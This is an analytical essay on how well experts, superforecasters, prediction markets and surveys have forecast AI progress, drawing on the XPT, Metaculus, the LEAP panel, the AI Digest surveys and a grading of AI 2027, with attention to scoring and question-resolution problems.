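In 2023, before any of the XPT's benchmark questions had resolved, Steinhardt used Metaculus forecasts to guess how they would turn out. The forecasts gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH the figures were 25% and 15%. The superforecasters' predictions were too low on both benchmarks, but neither score seems to have exceeded either group's 95th percentile, because even the superforecasters gave each result more than a 5% chance.

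### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Across all the resolved questions, the experts had no real advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A gap that size separates a forecaster in the middle of the field from one who beats 57% of it. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them near the 3rd percentile.

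However, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple baselines, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions. It would have done very badly on AI, though. In Steinhardt's contest, it would have missed the 2022 MATH score by 43 points, while the forecasters missed it by 38.

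Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to the top sixth. Weak evidence suggested that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but they didn't beat the trend. A median cancels errors in opposite directions. If three people expect scores of 40%, 70% and 95%, and the result is 72%, the median is only two points off even though two of the three forecasts were far off. It can't help when most people are wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

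### Why experts could win on AI and draw overall

These findings are compatible. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field, so the experts on the AI questions were mostly different people from those on nuclear weapons or climate. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a lead on those could be too small to show in the overall average. Experts also expected more progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate.

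Perhaps the AI experts understood something about language models that the superforecasters didn't. Or perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and the AI experts were lucky that theirs took off. Four closely related results aren't enough to show which explanation is right. Testing them would require AI questions on which progress was slow. Steinhardt's contest had one, on adversarial CIFAR-10, but there is no set of expert forecasts for it to compare with the Hypermind forecast.

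The XPT's experts were also unusual. About 42% of them had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the AI experts generally expected AI to gain various abilities somewhat sooner than other participants. So their better scores don't show that a typical AI researcher would have done as well.

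### No link to views on long-run risk

The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose forecasts of disaster to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI.

The resolved questions have not settled the matter. The institute found that participants' accuracy had close to zero correlation with their views on each long-run risk.

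This result is weaker evidence than it might seem, because people with very different fears often made similar short-run forecasts. A comment on the institute's announcement cites a finding that the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. If one person gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and another gives it 0.1%, but both expect a MATH score of 75% in 2024, their 2024 forecasts will be equally accurate whatever the actual score is. The institute has since said that at least some of its questions failed as early signs of long-run risk.

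In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These participants also overestimated how much risk other people saw. The paper suggests a psychological explanation, that people look harder for evidence supporting their own view when the result is less likely to embarrass them. That might be true, but it is also consistent to believe that AI will progress at an ordinary pace for a few years and become dangerous later.

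Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind, and fatigue seems to have been part of the reason. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten most of what he had read. Another said people were already making less effort by the time the two groups met, but thought other causes mattered more, such as that experts tended to rate risks too high and superforecasters too low.

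Very small probability estimates may also not mean much. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among the XPT's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even a much smaller effect would matter when comparing a 1% forecast with a 6% one.

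### The Unjournal's evaluation

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published two reviews of the original XPT report in 2024, including *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). They came out before the institute had scored the 38 questions, so they cover the tournament's design and forecasts but not the accuracy results.

The Unjournal later had Claude, an AI model, compare the reviewers' criticisms with the published paper. The resulting summary, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, but several of the points it lists affect what the scores can prove. Two of them are that the report didn't measure how far its estimates depended on one another, and that its confidence intervals didn't capture uncertainty properly. The intervals around the group medians show how much a median might change with a different sample of participants, not how unsure the participants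 were. If a hundred people all gave extinction a 1% chance, the interval would have no width, even if none of them knew much about the subject.

The evaluation also raised the possibility that dropouts biased the results. About a fifth of the superforecasters and half of the experts left before completing all four stages, leaving 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. This could affect the comparison if, say, the experts who stayed were the most worried or the most diligent. Some analyses in the published paper include data from people who left, but *Deep Analysis* found no formal test for this bias.

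The reviewers also asked whether showing people earlier forecasts might have anchored them. The published version discusses a related problem. It suggests that people may have found it hard to change positions they had taken in public, and that anonymous forecasts might work better next time.

### What will resolve in 2030

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The one most relevant to takeoff asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer depends on Bostrom's judgment alone, so some of the forecasters' uncertainty must have been about how he would judge.

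The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he says yes, and the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

Other questions should be easier to settle from published statistics. They cover US spending on computer research and development, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output from software and information services. These statistics would show some of a takeoff's possible economic effects, which a test like MATH can't show.

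The Forecasting Research Institute also wants to know whether people who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over five to eight, and whether those who are accurate over the longer period have different views about extinction. It plans a further comparison in 2050. If short-run accuracy doesn't predict accuracy even to 2030, there will be little reason to use it to choose between forecasts for 2100.

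### Metaculus's record on AI

Neither contest had enough resolved AI questions for a useful calibration curve, which plots how often events happened against the probabilities people gave them. Metaculus analysed a larger set in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), which covered the site's resolved AI questions up to May 2023. Of these, 64 had yes-or-no answers and 88 asked for a number or a date.

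Metaculus combines forecasts in two ways. The community prediction is a median that takes time into account. The Metaculus prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme, to correct for the caution that averaging tends to produce. The baseline is 50% on every yes-or-no question and an even spread over the possible answers to the others. Lower scores are better, and the skill columns use the skill score defined earlier:

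| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Skill | Continuous ranked probability score, 88 others | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.44 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.27 | 0.103 | 0.40 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |

Metaculus published the analysis to answer a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance". It was right to object, since both predictions beat the baselines. But these baselines are easy to beat. Anyone who knows that most proposed laws fail can do better than forecasting 50% every time, and the rules that outscored individual forecasters in the XPT would probably have been harder to beat.

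The Metaculus prediction was better than the community's on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the others. One analyst explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that making those forecasts more extreme increased the errors.

The calibration curve for the yes-or-no questions is consistent with good calibration but doesn't establish it. Metaculus put a 50% range around the observed frequency at each point, and about half of these ranges included the probability that forecasters had given. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would get about that result, but so might forecasters with quite large biases, because each point had so little data. If the 64 questions fell evenly into ten groups, each group would have about six. If six independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 53% chance that none of them happens, and the curve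 would then show 0% where it should show 10%.

Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, and the community still scored worse than its actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. That score is somewhat disappointing for a perfectly calibrated crowd, but well within the range of bad luck. On 64 independent questions, chance alone can easily move the share of events that happen by six percentage points, so people might not notice if the crowd's probabilities were all ten points too low.

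The questions also ranged from AI abilities to funding, export bans, new laws, company strategy and the popularity of research topics. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular kind. Mixing them could even hide a bias about capabilities, because a combined calibration curve can look fine when people expect too little of benchmarks and too much of something else. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a separate set of 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. An analysis of these found that forecasters' optimism about benchmarks differed significantly from their optimism about computing power and research publications.

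The same analysis suggests that AI questions are hard. The AI forecasts averaged a log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved numerical questions (higher is better here). This may be partly because fewer people answer AI questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that the typical AI question had 12 forecasts a quarter of the way through its life, compared with 39 for the typical question in the comparison group.

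The results also depend on the period covered. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 study that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster AI progress than occurred. Within a year, Minerva had far exceeded the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest. Metaculus's curve combines questions from before and after that change, and it stops in May 2023, more than two years before AI reached gold level at the Olympiad.

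## How have the expert surveys and panels since 2024 done so far?

Most of the evidence on recent AI forecasts comes from LEAP, which began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of roughly monthly surveys, and there are prizes for accuracy. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the typical superforecaster 90.

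About 28% of the experts who took part had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results.

When a question asks for a number, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the institute reports the median answer for each. The gap between the median 25th and 75th percentiles gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty panelists allowed for, though it isn't any one person's range.

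The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the XPT, but doesn't seem to have published scores for LEAP yet. It did comment on one early result in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, writing that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" AI progress. Todd (2026) gives a fuller comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd has been on the panel since August 2025 and chose which questions to discuss, so the selection may favour the title's conclusion.

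| Question | Median expert | Typical 25th–75th percentile | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 40% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 94% by September 2026, after corrections to the test |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | As above |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | Median only | 53% by the end of 2025 |
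| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Median only | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | Median only | 5.7% |
| Robotaxis' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 2–15% | About 0.5% in November 2026 |

Only two of these deadlines have passed, both at the end of 2025, and the panel's forecasts were modestly too low on both. The larger misses are on questions that close later. Early results on those questions over-represent forecasts that were too low, because a record score in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but no score before then can show that it was too high. The first five rows are also far from independent, since they all depend on progress in the same few language models.

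### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. When the panel made its forecasts in the summer of 2025, the latest record it had seen was 19%. According to Todd, the record was 40% at the end of that year. This was just inside the experts' range and above the public's range of 20% to 35%. Superforecasters had given much the same answers as experts.

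Scores then rose much faster. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) lists 51.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 87% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Todd reports that the record had reached 94% by September. The typical expert had put the chance of a score that high by the end of 2030 at no more than about one in four.

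But some of the rise came from corrections to the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones in the first three tiers, the ones LEAP asked about. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the number remaining as 295, which implies that there were originally 300 and that 43% of them were corrected or removed.

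A perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the old test if every one of those errors had made the official answer wrong, and about 67% if only a third of the problems had wrong answers. GPT-5.5's 51.7% was therefore close to the best possible score, and the rise from 52% to 87% exaggerates how much AI improved that spring. AI was also better at these problems in 2025 than the panelists could have known from the published scores.

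The corrections make the question awkward to resolve. Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch changes the problems, the institute will have someone test leading models on the original set from April 2025. If that isn't possible, it will decide the answer with help from at least three outside experts. On the original set, the experts' 55% for 2027 could be almost exactly right and their 75% for 2030 too high, even though AI can now solve nearly all the corrected problems. The institute may well avoid such a perverse result, but the panelists can't know in advance what it will do.

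Some panelists' written reasons show that they saw a large rise coming. One pointed out that scores on MATH, an earlier benchmark, had gone from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, and thought that FrontierMath could plausibly reach 70–80% or more by 2028. That comparison has been a better guide so far than the arguments of other panelists, who said that the fastest progress was over, that there wasn't enough good training data, or that AI companies might not care about mathematics.

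### Programming and the time horizon

LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The question counts the highest score on any version of the test, so lower scores later can't undo this result.

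A reader's comment below the institute's post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, four models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The expert forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was off by about three. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about 16% of the time, and with several models tested, one of them could easily score that high by chance.

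The later score is much harder to explain by luck. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the fifteen problems. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve eight or more only about 0.4% of the time. At least a quarter of superforecasters had expected 60% or more by 2030, so some of the panel allowed for scores this high, though not so soon.

The eighth survey asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

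That was already above the public's median. The other two groups' medians would also be too low unless the record rose by less than 13% in the rest of the year. Even if the time horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach almost five hours by the end of December. In October, Todd still thought a forecast of six hours was on track, which also suggests that the panel's medians were too low. But the institute's summary doesn't give the 75th percentiles, so the result may still fall inside many panelists' ranges.

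The same survey asked when the 80% time horizon would reach 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts, the reverse of the pattern in the XPT. If the horizon doubled once a year from May 2026, it would reach 8 hours in late 2027.

### Work, revenue and robotaxis

Forecasts about the use of AI have a more mixed record. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of US work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The miss was small compared with the panel's uncertainty, since the experts' combined forecast for that date had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points.

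The survey also gave panelists a current share of 2%, based on an early version of a study. A later version put the share at 4.1% for November 2024, with a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Panelists expected the share to double from 2%, but on the revised figures it rose by about 40%. Their forecast was too low for the level of use but too high for its growth, so this isn't good evidence that they underestimated AI.

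The revenue forecasts were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion, which may prove too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

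The forecast that most clearly looks too high is the one on robotaxis. LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 would be in vehicles that need no human driver. Experts forecast 7%, the public 5% and superforecasters 2%. The institute estimated that the share at the time was 0.27%, by dividing the roughly 36,000 daily rides of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, by 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day.

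In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day. If the total number of trips hasn't changed, that is about 0.5% of them. Reaching the experts' median of 7% would take around 950,000 rides a day, thirteen times as many, and even the bottom of their range, 2.3%, would take more than four times as many. Waymo's ridership took about nineteen months to double, so other companies would have to expand very quickly for the median to be right. The superforecasters' range of 1% to 4% is easier to reach, though it may also prove too high.

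In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, one superforecaster compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. He expected self-driving technology to be good enough well before it was widespread. His reasoning, which looks good so far, was that companies have to expand city by city and deal with different regulations in each place.

None of the XPT's resolved AI benchmark questions were ones where progress was slow, so the robotaxi question adds some evidence about how forecasters do in that case. Experts again expected more progress than superforecasters did, but this time they seem to have been less accurate. This is only one question, and its outcome depends on regulators and car production as well as AI capabilities.

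### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for each solution. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's second survey asked whether AI would solve another, or give substantial help in solving it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts' forecasts were:

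| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. One in ten put the probability for 2040 at 95% or more, and another one in ten put it at 10% or less.

Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics could cite the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said that June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. A mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to do creative work. Another panelist thought the economic incentives were weak, because these problems are much harder than most tasks companies would pay for.

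AI researchers had been more sceptical still. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, while LEAP's experts thought it more likely than not by 2040. Some of the difference may come from how the questions were worded, because LEAP's also counts human solutions that relied heavily on AI. AI also improved a great deal between the two surveys.

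Progress came much sooner than either group expected. Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

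Another of the problems is half solved. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, is well defined in four dimensions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) covers the result. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The prize also requires a proof of the "mass gap", roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, which was still open in late November.

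The Navier–Stokes solution came about a year after LEAP's survey. If the experts' 10% for 2027 is spread evenly over the time that remained, that implies only a 4% or 5% chance of a solution in the first year. Todd had given a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off". The median date from the researchers surveyed in 2024 was about 28 years too late.

### Why the question may stay open for years

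However, LEAP's question can't resolve as yes until Clay reports a solution and, if people found it with AI's help, the panel of five mathematicians has voted on that help. If Clay hasn't reported a solution by a deadline, the answer for that date is no.

Clay's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award of a prize. In the only case so far, the wait was more than seven years. The Navier–Stokes solution can't earn a prize before September 2028, and a seven-year wait would delay the prize until late 2033. LEAP's rules require only a credible report from Clay, not a prize, so LEAP could resolve the question sooner. But Clay may not comment until it has finished checking the solution.

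The median expert's Brier scores show how much depends on the timing:

| Clay first reports a solution in | Score for 2027 (10%) | Score for 2030 (20%) | Score for 2040 (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 2029 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 2033 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The forecasts and the mathematics are the same in every row, but the experts look excellent if Clay is slow and poor if it is fast. If Clay took longer, someone who correctly expected AI to solve a problem by 2027, and so gave that date 90%, would score 0.81, which is far worse than the typical expert's 0.01.

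Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities wrote that the waiting period made a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. Their forecasts may be good answers to the question but of little use for judging what they expected AI to do. For example, a panelist might have thought that AI had a 40% chance of solving a problem in time and that, if it did, Clay had a 50% chance of reporting it by 2030. That panelist should have answered 20%, the same as the median expert.

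If people solve a problem with AI's help, the panel of five could also find it hard to decide how much of the important work was the AI's. There has already been a dispute over credit for the Yang–Mills proof, when the committee that accepted it said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The rules don't clearly require a vote on a proof that AI found alone.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a similar question that doesn't depend on Clay. It requires an AI to solve a problem independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof, so waiting for publication can still delay the result. A proof that people made with AI wouldn't count, even if it met LEAP's standard for substantial help. The 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030.

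LEAP has already had a near miss of this kind on government policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. Forecasters who expected governments to step in early were close to right, but their scores don't reflect that so far.

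### A biological threshold that AI had already reached

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released the study *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. In it, biosecurity experts and superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how much that chance would rise if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems.

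The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. Most experts didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists before the study came out, in a test whose results appeared in April 2025.

This was a larger error than most of those on LEAP's benchmarks, because the experts were wrong about AI that was only months away. Taken at face value, their forecasts imply that the risk is now five times what they estimated it would be without the new ability. The experts might instead conclude that a written test is a weaker measure of the danger than they had assumed, since someone can know how to fix an experiment without being able to carry it out.

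We probably won't learn soon which conclusion is right, because five years without such an epidemic is likely either way. The chance is 93% if the risk is 1.5% a year and 98.5% if it is 0.3%. Forecasts of when the ability would arrive could be checked within months, but the risk estimate that depends on that ability may go untested for decades.

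## Did forecasters who expected fast progress do better?

Most of the wrong forecasts so far have been too low. A fairer way to test whether people who expected fast progress did better is to identify them first, record their forecasts in advance and score all of them, because anyone can look back and find a bold forecast that came true.

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, comes close to testing this. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the organisers advertised the survey on Twitter, on their mailing list and through people they knew. They did not select respondents for skill.

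Epoch AI reports that half of the volunteers expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. The median expert in the large 2023 survey said 2047. Three-quarters of the volunteers gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
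|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
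| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of an expert's solution.

The benchmark forecasts were good. Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On average, 81% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the benchmark results, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. This is limited evidence of calibration, because many people were forecasting the same five results and fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a range.

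Some of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. On Cybench, the organisers gave the record as 35% because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error.

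Part of the error on revenue also came from an outdated starting point. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. So even people who expected human-level machines within about five years underestimated how fast AI companies would grow.

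Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues at first expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14.

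### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others (higher is better). That difference is tiny relative to the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and Epoch AI found that it wasn't statistically significant.

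We would expect this when results fall on both sides of the median forecast. A forecaster who went higher than the median on every question would have scored better than the median on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but worse on SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

However, the comparison can't show how real sceptics would have done. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, most of the "long timelines" group expected them in the 2030s. When a person expects human-level AI can also have little to do with how fast they expect benchmark scores to rise. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with that view might expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much.

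Some people who expected very fast progress did well. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the group's staff who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They gained most on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than the median respondent, and on public concern, where they expected a smaller rise. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

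Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, came third. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she had forecast at $17 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

### What the o3 announcement changed

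In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Of the 413 people ranked, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after, so comparing the two groups shows how forecasters reacted to a sudden jump.

The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly 11%, about 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 had passed that forecast a year early. The later group's median was roughly 51%, about 10 points too high. A 22-point rise in the record had therefore raised the median forecast by about 40 points.

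This also means the survey's near-perfect median of 40% was partly an accident. It combined forecasts from one group that were much too low with forecasts from another group, twice as large, that were somewhat too high. If OpenAI had waited until February to announce o3, the survey's median would probably have been close to 11%, and FrontierMath would have been its worst benchmark forecast.

About half of the later group's error may have come from a difference in testing. OpenAI had tested o3 internally, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, where o3 scored at most 18.7%. Other forecasters also overreacted. Fifteen people on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gave a median of 65.7% for the same question. In Epoch AI's analysis, the writer admits expecting a score clearly above 50% and thinking even 75% reasonable. LEAP's experts, who answered the following summer, underestimated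 the result by about as much as AI Digest's later respondents overestimated it.

Timing seems to have mattered at least as much as a forecaster's general view of AI. The staff member who came 16th overall was 14th among those who answered after o3, so that group took 14 of the top 16 places. It made up two-thirds of the field, so its expected share was about 11 places, and it would get 14 or more by chance only about 6% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, answered before o3 and came 41st, and 33 of the 40 people ahead of him answered after it. However, people chose when to answer, so the earlier and later groups may have differed in other ways.

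### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The forecasts are for the end of December, so there are no final results yet.

Forecasts for mathematics again seem to have been too low. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copied one of the survey's questions, about the hardest set of FrontierMath problems. Early in 2026, traders gave a 13% chance that the best score would reach 80% during the year. Traders on another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, later put the chance at 99%. Epoch AI's corrections to the problems probably explain some of the increase.

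Cotra predicted which of ten tasks AI would achieve by the end of 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. She reviewed the predictions on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly achieved two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably achieved a third, making a simple visual novel. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had met the spirit of her prediction about publishable mathematics, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

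She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities show this less clearly. They implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if successes were spread evenly. The actual number was two to four, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made unusually detailed predictions, which makes it easier to grade than most bold forecasts. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared its predictions with what happened during 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). On the numerical predictions, the group found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. It judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

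Results for individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

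The result also depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power a less important measure of progress than abilities.

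By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%. Part of the increase may have come from the group no longer counting its benchmark predictions for mid-2025. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

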